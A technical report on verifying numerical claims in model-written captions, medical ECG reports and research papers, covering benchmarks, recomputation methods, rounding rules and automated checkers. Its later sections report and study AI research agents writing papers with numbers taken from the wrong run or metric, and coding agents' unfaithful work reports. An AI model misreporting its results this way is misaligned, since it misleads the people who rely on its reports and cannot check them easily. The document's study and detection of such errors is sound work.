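A program that calculates standard deviations correctly for long series shouldn't fail on short ones. The failures probably arise because there are two common definitions, one dividing by n and the other by n − 1. The results differ by 12% for five values but by less than 1% for 77, so with a 5% tolerance the choice of definition matters for series of up to ten values. In agriculture, diet and Walmart sales, every model with separate results scored zero, including the one writing programs, which suggests that the reference values were missing. But the weakness is real, since GPT-4o got fewer than half of the standard deviations right on the crime series, where the definition hardly matters.

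### Fine-tuning and programs

The researchers fine-tuned open models on 16,000 captions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The effect on means ranged from a large gain for Idefics 2 to a loss for SmolVLM, which fell from 47.6% to 43.3%. LLaVA 1.6 barely changed.

Fine-tuning also made models state more numbers. In about 1,300 captions by Idefics 2, the share that mentioned a mean or another typical value rose from 14.0% to 95.5%. Given the accuracies above, 100 captions would have contained about 6 correct and 8 wrong means before training, and 82 correct and 13 wrong ones afterwards. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures count slightly different things, but it shows how a model can become much more accurate per claim and still write more false claims. *CaTS-Bench* attributes the change to the training method. Most training captions state a mean, so a model that always gives one,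 even a wrong one, matches them better than a model that gives none.

The most accurate mean values came from a 32-billion-parameter version of QwenVL that wrote Python code to calculate the statistics and insert them into the caption. About 90% of the programs ran at the first attempt. Comparing this version with plain QwenVL is unfair, because the plain model had only 7 billion parameters. The larger model's means were also more accurate than GPT-4o's, but its numeric fidelity was lower, so correct calculation didn't ensure that the caption included the numbers the human editors had chosen.

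Supplying the statistics also reduces errors. In a separate check on the training captions, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 50 captions with background information and precalculated statistics, and 49 were factually correct. Without either, 5 of 50 were correct. Those 50 captions also lacked basic context such as units and places, so missing statistics explain only part of the drop. The result is also consistent with errors accumulating, since a caption counted as correct only if everything in it was correct.

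### Removing the plot and printing the values

Two experiments on older open models show how little the plot contributed. The first removed the plot and left the text unchanged. Numeric fidelity changed by at most 0.033 for five of the six models and by 0.119 for the other, Idefics 2. The second mapped attention in LLaVA 1.6 and found more on titles and axis labels than on the line, although such maps are weak evidence of what a model uses.

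The second experiment used the same plot with and without its values printed on it. Printed values raised accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points for means, 0 to 31 for maxima and 9 to 26 for minima. Having digits to copy also improved accuracy in the tests on charts with and without value labels.

In one example, LLaVA 1.6 described an index for El Salvador twice. Given the series as text, it reported the correct peak value, 102.48, but the wrong year. Given only the plot, it made up values, including 90.5 for 2009.

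A model given a time series as text can still match values to the wrong times. When GPT-5.1 was asked for the value at a given time in a long hourly series, it chose correctly from four options only 23–35% of the time, while a few lines of code answered every question correctly.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a plot of the heart's electrical activity, usually from 12 viewpoints, or leads. Reports give the heart rate and several intervals within each beat. One of them, the QT interval, depends on the heart rate, so doctors use a corrected value, QTc. Bazett's formula is the best-known correction:

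QTc = QT / √RR,

where RR is the time between beats in seconds. With a QT of 400 milliseconds and a heart rate of 94 beats per minute, QTc is about 500 milliseconds, a common threshold for a high risk of dangerous heart rhythms. If a model reads the QT interval correctly but puts the heart rate at 79, QTc comes out at about 459. On standard ECG paper, that mistake corresponds to measuring 19 millimetres between beats instead of 16.

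Errors of this size are typical of general models. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*) showed five models 13 ECGs, five times each. The models estimated heart rate and classified six other features, such as whether the QTc was normal or prolonged. Consistency in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if a model always repeats its answer for the same ECG and 0 if its answers agree no more often than by chance.

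| Model | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Correct categories | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 14.8 | 64.4% | 0.605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5 | 64.6% | 0.513 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.2 | 52.3% | 0.727 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 31.7 | 64.9% | 0.030 |
| Grok 4.1 | 46.7 | 58.2% | 0.198 |

Always choosing the most common category would have scored 75.6%, more than any model. On QTc, the same strategy would have scored 69.2%, while the models scored 38.5–67.7%. Claude was the most consistent model and the least accurate, so consistent answers were not a sign of accuracy. Thirteen ECGs are too few to rank the models, but a heart-rate error of 15 or more is large enough to matter in a report.

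*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, July 2026), a larger test, also found ECGs difficult. It tested seven models on 13 kinds of task from heart clinics. Reading ECG images had the lowest average score, 17.25 out of 100, and the best model scored 20.15. Organising existing written test reports had the highest average, 86.38. The ECG task scored rhythms and major abnormalities, not measured intervals, and the models had no tools. The absolute scores may be unreliable, because the models did worse than guessing on the ethics questions, which Li and colleagues say may be partly due to a faulty answer key. But as in *CaTS-Bench*, the models handled findings much better when they received them as text.

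General models may also describe features that fit a diagnosis instead of features in the recording. Xu and colleagues found that leading language models followed medical criteria well but seemed to make up supporting signal features afterwards. A wrong diagnosis could then cause several wrong numbers in one report. *Holtercare-Bench* (2026) reports that current models also struggle to locate events precisely in longer recordings.

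Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, tried to tie the text to measurements through training. A conventional program first measured the heart rate, intervals and wave heights for each beat in all 12 leads. DeepSeek-V3.1 then turned these measurements into 30,000 written interpretations, using thresholds and diagnostic rules from a textbook. After training an 8-billion-parameter model on these and other examples, the researchers rewarded it for including key evidence at each step:

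reward = evidence phrases found / evidence phrases in the reference.

The finished model, ECG-R1, scored 80.29 for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 31.48 for GPT-5.1-Instant. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, which could favour ECG-R1 because ECG-R1 was trained on text DeepSeek-V3.1 had written. But four cardiologists also preferred ECG-R1 on 100 cases, rating its factual accuracy 4.34 out of 5, against 2.83 for GPT-5.1-Instant. The advantage of specialised models may depend on the test. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, PULSE, an earlier ECG model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.1-Instant for diagnostic accuracy, but *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* found PULSE only slightly better overall than ChatGPT-5.

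None of these scores directly measures whether the intervals in ECG-R1's text are correct. In use, the model receives the ECG as an image, a signal or both, but not the program's measurements. Training makes it more likely to write plausible, well-supported numbers, but a stated interval can still differ from the measured one. Because earlier models handled interval measurements imprecisely, *ECG-Agent* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that calls tools while it answers, so it can copy a measured value into the text instead of generating one.

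## Recomputing claims from the data

If the data behind a plot is available, a person or program can recompute each quantitative claim in a report and compare the result with the text. The check should use the data rather than the plot, because a second reading of the plot can be wrong in the same way as the first.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by having their Claude Sonnet 5 coding agent answer the same 500 PlotGround questions from the paper's text plus figures, source tables or both:

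| Evidence | Within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.408 | 139 s |
| Source tables | 97.4% | $0.113 | 51 s |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.115 | 51 s |

Replacing figures with tables cut the error rate by about three quarters and the cost by 72%. The median error among correct answers fell from 0.39% to 0.001%. When the agent had both tables and figures, it opened the table for 492 questions and a figure for only 20. The comparison favours tables somewhat, because the researchers computed the correct answers from them. But a report on a pump or an outbreak makes claims about measurements, so a checker should also judge those claims against the data.

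Sometimes the plot itself is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that did not match their deposited data, including a bar that ended at about 7.7 where the table gave 8.28. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure in all eight, so checking them against the data would have marked correct readings as errors. If a claim fails against the data but matches the plot, someone should check how the plot was made.

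### The procedure

1. Find each claim. Words such as "doubled", "highest" and "steadily" make quantitative claims without any digits.
2. Classify it as a value, extreme, average, change, ranking, trend or spectral peak.
3. Identify the series, period, unit and operation.
4. Recompute the result without using the number in the text.
5. Compare the two, allowing for rounding.
6. Return "supported", "contradicted" or "underspecified".

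A claim is underspecified if reasonable ways of calculating it lead to different verdicts. "Demand averaged 90 kW" doesn't state the period or the kind of average, but if Building A never used more than 80 kW, the claim is wrong for all of them. If the data doesn't cover the claim at all, as with the previous day's peak in the office-building example, none of the three verdicts fits, and the checker should record what is missing.

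Most of the ambiguity comes up in the third step:

| Kind of claim | Operation | What the text often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Look up one reading | The time zone, or whether it is an hourly mean |
| Extreme | Find the highest or lowest reading | The period |
| Average | Divide the sum by the count | How to treat missing readings |
| Change | Compare the end with the start | The starting point, and whether the change is in units or per cent |
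| Ranking | Sort | How to treat ties |
| Trend | Fit a slope and test it | The period |
| Spectral peak | Compute a spectrum and find its maximum | The window length |

Many claims in real reports are neither fully verified nor refuted when checked. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) classified 77,272 claims in memos by four AI agents. About 44% were verified, 35% partially verified, 7% unverified and 12% not applicable. Only 1.4% were refuted, but at about 54 claims per memo, that is roughly three refuted claims for every four memos. For three of the agents, wrong numerical values accounted for 61%, 79% and 88% of the refuted claims.

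### A worked example

Suppose a sensor's weekly readings are 41, 44, 43, 47, 52, 50, 55 and 58, and a model writes five sentences about them:

| Claim | Recomputed from the data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Readings were up 41%." | (58 − 41) / 41 = 41.46% | Supported |
| "They averaged 50.2." | 390 / 8 = 48.75 | Contradicted |
| "They rose every week." | They fell in weeks 3 and 6 | Contradicted |
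| "The second-highest reading was 52." | It was 55 | Contradicted |
| "The largest weekly rise was in week 5." | The rise was 5 in both week 5 and week 7 | Underspecified |

The first claim is missing a starting point, but the two obvious choices are the same here because the first reading is also the lowest. No run of consecutive weeks averages 50.2, so choosing a different period can't explain the wrong average.

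The number 52 is in the data, but it is the third-highest reading. A program that only checked whether each number appears in the data would accept this claim.

The last claim is true if the rise is measured as a percentage of the previous reading, which gives 10.6% in week 5 and 10.0% in week 7. In the sensor's own units, the rise was 5 in both weeks. A useful checker returns both results, so the writer can change the sentence to "Readings rose most in weeks 5 and 7, by 5 each time."

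### Rounding and tolerance

A rounded number stands for a range that extends half a unit of its last digit in each direction. If r is the number in the text, x the recomputed value and u the unit of the last stated digit, the claim passes when

|r − x| ≤ u / 2.

"Up 41%" therefore covers 40.5% to 41.5%, which includes 41.46%. "Up 41.4%" would fail, because it covers only 41.35% to 41.45%. When the true value is exactly halfway between two rounded values, as with 48.75, the rule accepts both 48.7 and 48.8, because software packages round halves differently.

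The 5% relative tolerance common in tests of plot reading is much too loose here, because it would accept an average of 50.2, which is 3.0% above the true value.

A wider tolerance is justified when a claim is hedged, as in "about 50", or when it gives a whole number ending in zeros, since "1,200 cases" may be an exact count or a figure rounded to the nearest hundred.

Rounding in the data can also make a correct claim differ from the recomputed value. If the sensor's software rounded each reading to a whole number, a first reading of 41 could have been anywhere from 40.5 to 41.5, and a last reading of 58 anywhere from 57.5 to 58.5, so the true rise lies between 38.6% and 44.4%. A writer with the unrounded readings could correctly report 43%, and a checker with only the rounded ones shouldn't call that wrong.

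### Trends

To check "readings rose by about 2.4 a week", fit a straight line. With weeks numbered i = 1 to 8 and readings xᵢ, the slope is

b = Σ(i − ī)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(i − ī)² = 100 / 42 = 2.38,

where ī and x̄ are the averages. The claim agrees with this slope. Whether the rise is more than chance depends on how far the readings scatter around the line. Their residual standard deviation, which divides by n − 2 = 6, is 1.70. The standard error of the slope is therefore 1.70 / √42 = 0.26, and the 95% confidence interval is 2.38 ± 2.45 × 0.26, or about 1.7 to 3.0. It excludes zero, which supports a claim of an upward trend.

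The Mann-Kendall test checks for a trend without assuming a straight line. It compares every reading with every later one, adding 1 for each rise and subtracting 1 for each fall. Of the 28 pairs among the eight readings, 26 rise and two fall (44 to 43 and 52 to 50), so the total is S = 24. Only 35 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight different readings give a total of 24 or more. Including equally strong falls doubles this to 70, so the probability of such a result by chance is 0.17%.

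For longer series without ties, software can use the approximation

Z = (S − 1) / √(n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18)

for positive S, and compare Z with a standard normal distribution. Here Z is 2.85, which gives a probability of 0.4%. With only eight readings, the exact count is better.

Both methods assume that deviations from the trend are independent, which often isn't true of time series. A warm week, for example, tends to follow a warm week. If neighbouring deviations have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the standard error in a long series is about 1.7 times as large as the usual formula gives. Seasonal cycles cause similar problems, since temperatures in most of the Northern Hemisphere rise from January to July every year.

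Claims of stability need a different check. A trend that isn't statistically significant may still be large, especially in a short series. The data support "demand was stable" only if the confidence interval for the slope excludes any change large enough to matter to the reader.

### Spectral peaks

A checker can test the claim "the pump vibrated most strongly at 41 Hz" by computing the spectrum from the recording and finding the frequency where it peaks. It should use the same stretch of the recording and the same window length and shape as the original plot. For a scalogram, it also needs the same wavelet and scaling.

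The computed frequencies are

Δf = samples per second / samples in the window

apart, and the strongest frequency is uncertain by about half that spacing. With the pump's one-second window and its 1 Hz spacing, a maximum at 41 Hz supports the claim. With the 0.1-second window and its 10 Hz spacing, the maximum would appear at 40 Hz for any steady vibration between about 35 and 45 Hz. The claim is then more precise than the spectrum. The checker should call it underspecified, or use a longer window if the vibration was steady for long enough.

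Adding zeros to the end of the window brings the computed frequencies closer together but doesn't make it easier to separate two vibrations. With a Hann window, two equally strong vibrations must be about 2Δf apart to be told apart, where Δf is the frequency spacing without the added zeros. Checking a claim of separate vibrations at 40 and 41 Hz therefore requires a window of about two seconds.

Even noise has a strongest frequency. In a single spectrum of random noise with 500 independent frequencies, the highest power is on average 6.8 times the mean, or about 8 dB above it. A peak of that height supports the claim "the maximum was at 41 Hz" but not "the pump has a vibration at 41 Hz". Averaging the spectra of several windows makes it easier to distinguish a steady vibration from noise, because the random peaks shrink and the vibration's peak remains.

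### Errors in the checker

A checker is more likely to make mistakes when finding the claims and translating each one into a calculation than when running the calculation, which a computer will do correctly.

*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on translating claims into code. Four open models wrote statements such as "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" about invented 15-row tables. Each model then wrote a Python check for every statement, seeing the column names but not the values. People judged 2,400 of the statements, and the checks' results matched their judgments on 91.2%. Agreement ranged from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B.

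Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that the checks marked as false. Eida and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores are conservative, which is right for the overall score. But the checks were about equally accurate on true and false statements, wrongly rejecting 8.9% of the true ones and wrongly accepting 8.2% of the false ones. There were more wrong rejections mainly because most of the statements were true.

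For the same reason, false alarms are common even with a good checker. The figures for GPT-OSS 120B imply that its checks marked 34 of 600 statements as false, and 14 of those were true, so a person should review a flagged claim before deleting it. Some mistakes are easy to spot. Several checks treated "most" as "all", and at least eight reported no violations but still returned "false".

In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could turn phrases from scientific papers into queries on the papers' tables. It succeeded in 74.9% of cases when it could see the number or word that the query should produce, and 57.1% when it couldn't. The lower figure is the relevant one for checking claims, because a model that sees the claimed number can keep trying queries until one returns it, which could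 make a false claim look supported.

The success rate also depended on the kind of claim. It was 97% for highest and lowest values, 77% for simple lookups, 20% for differences and 0% for rankings. Models newer than GPT-4o should do better, but differences and rankings are still sensible places to start a manual review.

A query can also return the right answer by coincidence. In one case, GPT-4o's query read the row for a system called LSTM2 instead of LSTM but still returned the right answer on the original table. Piscitelli and colleagues exposed the mistake by changing the data and running the query again. Of 300 such tests, 121 revealed at least one error. A checker can test its own queries the same way, using tables in which no two values are equal.

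Running the translation more than once can expose other mistakes. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026), each model translated the same ten questions into database queries 50 times. On one question, several models were right every time, while another was right only half the time. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to have a person check the query, though agreement doesn't prove that it is correct.

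Choosing the series and the period is especially hard when the claim comes from outside the data. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) pairs 304 claims from fact-checking organisations with a database of 400 time series. Similar series, such as total, cumulative and per-person emissions, can lead to different verdicts, and so can different dates. For a 2021 claim by Boris Johnson about emissions and economic growth, Gemini 2.5 Pro used data from 1990 to 2019, which supported the claim. The human annotators extended the period to 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

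Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict on 63.6% of the claims. About 54% of the claims in the collection were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would have scored only about ten points lower. A report on a known plot is easier to check, because the program that drew the plot can pass its series and dates to the checker.

These studies don't show how many claims a checker misses, because Eida and colleagues started from separate statements, and Piscitelli and colleagues built a component to find claims in running text but evaluated only the translation. If a checker finds 90% of the claims and gives the right verdict on 91% of those, it handles only 82% of all claims correctly. A simple safeguard is to list every number in the report that isn't part of a checked claim, though this won't catch claims written without numerals, such as "doubled" or "the highest since March".

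### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Instead of searching finished text for claims, a system can require the model to link each number to a data record as it writes. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposed such a protocol in September 2025. It has four steps:

1. The data source returns records. Each has an identifier, a quantity, a place or other entity, a time, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes the text and puts each number inside a tag that contains the record's identifier.
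3. The program that displays the text looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the tag.
4. The program puts a verification mark on numbers that match and a warning on tagged numbers that don't. Numbers without a tag get no mark.

The system's operator or the data provider decides what counts as a match. The options are exact equality, equality after rounding, equality after a change of scale (such as thousands), and a tolerance that applies only if the text includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's example, the World Bank lists economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the program showed a warning because the rule required exact equality.

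The rounding rule can accept inaccurate numbers because it rounds both numbers to the same precision before comparing them. If the policy allows whole numbers, the program accepts 6.4 for a record of 5.7, since both round to 6. The half-unit rule above would reject 6.4 because it is given to one decimal place but is off by 0.7.

The protocol guarantees that a number gets a mark only if it matches an existing record under the chosen policy. The model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" or adding a tick, because the display program assigns it separately. Loosening the policy can add marks but never remove them.

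The guarantee doesn't cover whether the record or the sentence around the number is true. It also doesn't cover derived values such as ratios and averages, which Solatorio leaves to future work. In the worked example, "up 41%" is correct but would get no mark because no record contains the percentage. "The second-highest reading was 52" would get a mark if the model linked the number to the record for week 5. To cover percentages like the 41%, a program could calculate common changes and averages in advance and store each as a record.

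Any number the model doesn't tag stays unverified, so coverage depends on how consistently it adds tags. Solatorio reports reasonable tagging rates in early experiments but gives no figures.

### Nomad's grounding score

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser check for reports that cite documents and databases. The Nomad system explores a collection of sources and reports what it finds. To score the numbers in a report, a program extracts them with fixed rules, converts forms such as "$1.5M" to 1,500,000, and searches the cited sources for the same number. This scoring does not use a language model.

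| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, list item or table row | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section or the system's working history | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, although the sentence cites a different one | 0.4 |
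| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, although the sentence cites a different one | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the cited source is unavailable | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, in any other case | 0 |

The report's score is the average score of all its numbers. If two numbers score 1.0, one scores 0.4 and one scores 0, the report gets 0.6.

This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it searches for numbers without recomputing them. If the only source were the list of eight readings, the correct average of 48.75 would score zero, and the false claim about the second-highest reading would get the maximum score. In a similar example from Jia and colleagues, a report gives 15% as the growth in revenue, but in the cited source it is the growth in the number of users.

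They therefore also have a language model judge whether the source supports the whole claim. On reports about research papers, Nomad and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored almost the same for numbers (65.9 and 64.7 out of 100), but for support of whole claims Nomad scored 45.5 and o3-deep-research 82.4. Systems with similar scores for numbers can therefore differ widely in whether their sentences are right.

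### Letting a program write the numbers

A model can write down the wrong number even when it has the right query result. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that queries a database and writes reports from the results. One of its developers checked 50 numerical claims and found no query that was clearly wrong, though three were uncertain. But five of the numbers didn't match the results they cited. The sample is small. This kind of error is easy to prevent by not having the model copy numbers.

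The model can write "Readings rose by [percentage change]", and a program can fill in the placeholder from the data. This prevents copying errors, but the model can still choose the wrong placeholder or write "fell" when the readings rose.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, compared this approach with a stricter one, which they call claim-locked reporting. A program first builds a list of permitted claims, each with its numbers, direction, source and how strongly the report may state it. The program also writes the numbers into the report, and the model supplies only the connecting text. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote reports on brain scans and clinical trials with each method:

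| Method | Same numbers in repeated brain-scan reports | Same numbers in repeated trial reports | Invented trial results | Reversed directions in trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 74.7% | 5.9% | 14 of 117 |
| Model selects values for a template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 2.5% | 17 of 119 |
| Program fixes the claims | 98.5% | 100.0% | None found | 0 of 116 |

The first two columns show how much the numbers overlap when the same method runs again on the same data. The last two columns matter more, because near-perfect overlap is expected when a program writes the numbers, and a report can repeat the same mistake every time. The template did no better than free writing at getting the direction of changes right. A report could still describe an increase as a decrease, even though a program had filled in the values.

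Some automatic scores miss reversed trends. FActScore, which measures how well a source supports a text's individual facts, gave a perfect score to a report that had turned a decrease into an increase, because the report reused numbers from the source. It gave zero to a correct report of a rise from 2.77 to 5.76.

Fixed claims can also keep a number together with a qualification it needs. One analysis found 10,041 differences between the brain connections of people with and without obesity, but only eight remained after adjusting for body mass index. A report written from a template could give the 10,041 alone. The stricter method put both figures in one claim and ruled out the phrase "independent obesity effect".

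Locking the claims in this way limits a report to findings someone has prepared for, and any mistake in the underlying analysis carries over into the text. The approach suits routine monitoring, where each report covers the same few quantities. For more varied text, Piscitelli and colleagues replace individual phrases, including words such as "growing" and "better", with queries. If new data shows a fall instead of a rise, the word changes along with the number.

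## Real numbers attached to the wrong quantity

The easiest automatic check to build searches the data for each number in the report. It cannot catch a real number attached to the wrong quantity, because that number is in the data. For example, if a report says Building B peaked at 80 kW when that reading came from Building A, a search of the day's readings will find 80 in Building A's series, and the false claim will pass. In a large dataset, most invented numbers will also pass, because they match some reading by chance.

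### Matches by chance

Take 10,000 readings spread evenly between 0 and 100, with one decimal. A sensor that records once a minute produces about that many in a week. There are 1,001 possible values, so each occurs about ten times on average. The probability that a particular value never occurs is

(1000 / 1001)^10,000 ≈ 0.005%.

The chance that all 1,001 values occur is over 95%, so the search would almost certainly find any number in the range that a model invented.

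More decimals or fewer readings make a match more informative. If the readings and the claim have three decimals, only about 10% of the possible values occur among the readings. With one decimal but only 24 hourly readings, about 2% do. But long series are common. In the database that Strong and Vlachos used for fact-checking, time series average around 11,000 records, and some have over 80,000.

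Bayes' rule shows how much a match is worth:

odds that the claim is right after a match = odds before × P(match if right) / P(match if wrong).

If the wrong claims contain invented numbers, the last fraction is about 1 for the 10,000 readings, so a match gives almost no evidence that a claim is correct. For the 24 hourly readings, the fraction is about 42. If the wrong claims contain misattributed numbers, the fraction is 1 for both datasets, so using a small dataset helps detect invented numbers but not misattributed ones.

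In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared figures in disaster reports with social-media posts from the same day and checked by hand whether the matches were real. Of 25 official figures that also occurred in the posts, 21 matched by coincidence, compared with only one of 25 figures from machine-written reports. Language models had written those reports from the posts, while the official figures generally came from elsewhere. A match is therefore better evidence if the writer is known to have used the data, although the writer may still have picked the wrong entry. The check also found that 5 of 50 figures the search had missed were in the posts.

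### How numbers get swapped

Many misattributions occur when a model gives a value the label next to the correct one. In an example from *ChartLens* (2026), a model read the value 6 correctly but assigned it to "Increased a little" instead of the adjacent column, "Increased a lot". *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* describes models that swapped two adjacent rows of a table or confused operating cash flow with free cash flow. In time series, the wrong label is often a date. The LLaVA caption for El Salvador's index, for example, put the peak in 2018 instead of 2017.

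Such errors also occur when a model receives the data as text instead of a plot. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models tables and questions about them. The share of responses that miscited or left out table content ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. These rates overstate misattribution because they also include omissions and invented values. Telling Qwen3-8B to match the table exactly lowered its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Almost half of its responses with such an error still reached the right final answer, so checking only the answer would have missed them. After making an error, models often repeated it, relying on their own text instead of the table.

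### Papers written by AI research agents

The most detailed evidence on misattributed numbers comes from papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. According to a language model used as a judge, 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check, and 85 submissions contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

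In October 2026, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined where such numbers came from. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by comparing them with the files the agents had left behind:

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
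| Not found | No entry supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the files but came from the wrong source. Weighting to correct for how the researchers sampled the claims lowered the share to 81%. The six that weren't in the files may not have been invented either, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it or quote one from earlier literature.

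The same kinds of error recurred. In the table, a seed is the starting point for a run's random numbers, and researchers average over several seeds to reduce the effect of chance.

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A relative error of 0.045 | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
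| Wrong aggregation | An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for one setup | The error of a different setup |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A configuration value |

Two annotators, both from the research team, separately labelled 48 of the claims and agreed on 41. The first annotator then revised four labels that broke the written rules, which raised agreement to 45.

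The 81% shows that the values occur in the files, but not how they got into the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have matched something too, and could have been labeled "wrong source". The patterns are stronger evidence of misattribution, because an invented fidelity would be unlikely to match the baseline's fidelity to four decimals. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few cases were matches with unrelated lines, but they don't count the claims in each pattern.

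The judge's verdicts also suggest poor record-keeping more than invention. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether they matched their code, 38% of those on whether their numbers could be traced, and 1% of those on hard-coded results. One paper, for example, claimed 400 rounds of training, but its logs showed 320.

The share of misattribution varies by setting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified only 28 cases (8.3%) as misattributed evidence. Coding agents' reports mostly describe actions and tests rather than measured values, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

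### A checker that looks at the words around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that tests, without a language model, whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It compares the paper with the agent's files, whereas GRIM and statcheck test whether reported statistics are consistent with one another.

The checker extracts numbers that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. For each one, it collects the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the result files but ignores the paper itself, code and notes, because an agent writing a number down isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

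**Rounding match.** Let v be the number in the paper, d its number of decimals and u a value in the files. The two match if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d).

This is the half-unit rule for rounded numbers. For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

**Word overlap.** Let C be the set of words around the claim and E the set of words that label the file entry, including its file path. The score is

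s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words they share and |C ∪ E| the number of different words in both sets together. If the claim has eight words and the entry five, one shared word gives a score of 0.10 and two give 0.21. The checker keeps the highest score S among all matching entries, and S has to reach 0.12.

**Decoys.** A high score can also be luck, especially if a file contains many similar numbers under similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten wrong values, leaving the words unchanged:

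v + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8, ±10.

For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker then computes

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least S) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. If no decoy scores as high as the real value, p is 1/11, or 0.09. A single tie raises it to 0.18, and the claim fails.

A claim that passes all three tests is "certified". A claim whose value matches but that fails the word or decoy test is "unattributed". A claim with no usable match is "untraced".

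In the study, one paper stated that an entropy, a measure of disorder, rose to 0.8749 bits. The value matched two entries, the better of which was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and had the value 0.87487. That entry scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value matched 24 entries, so a plain search would have accepted it. But the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the limit, so the checker left the claim unattributed. Human reviewers labelled the first claim "traceable" and the second "wrong source".

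### Results

The table compares four methods on the 211 labelled claims that were real results. The last column covers altered numbers, all wrong, that the checker did not use as decoys.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 53 | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Value and word overlap, ignoring bulk data | 95 | 8 | 19% |
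| Full checker, with decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | about 150 | 19 | not tested |

Plain matching accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. The full checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. The researchers fixed the checker's limits before labelling any claims, so they couldn't have tuned the limits to the labels. The checker certified only about a third of all traceable claims, after a correction for the sample containing more certified claims than usual.

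Word overlap removed most of the misattributed numbers, and the decoys added little protection against them. The decoys mainly helped against invented numbers, cutting false acceptances of altered numbers from 19% to 1.3%. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similar meaning made the checker worse, because the exact word matters when telling a mean from a standard deviation. At about the same precision, it certified 21 claims instead of 57 on a subset of 129.

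Claude Opus 5.5 received the text around each claim and the three best entries the checker had found. It recognised nearly all the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, and all 19 were misattributed. A language model can evidently accept a plausible number from the wrong run even when it is shown the entry.

The two methods worked best together. On the subset of 129, the checker certified 57 claims, of which 51 were traceable. The model agreed on 52 of the 57, including all 51 traceable ones, so requiring agreement removed five of the six errors. With so few errors, the exact benefit is uncertain.

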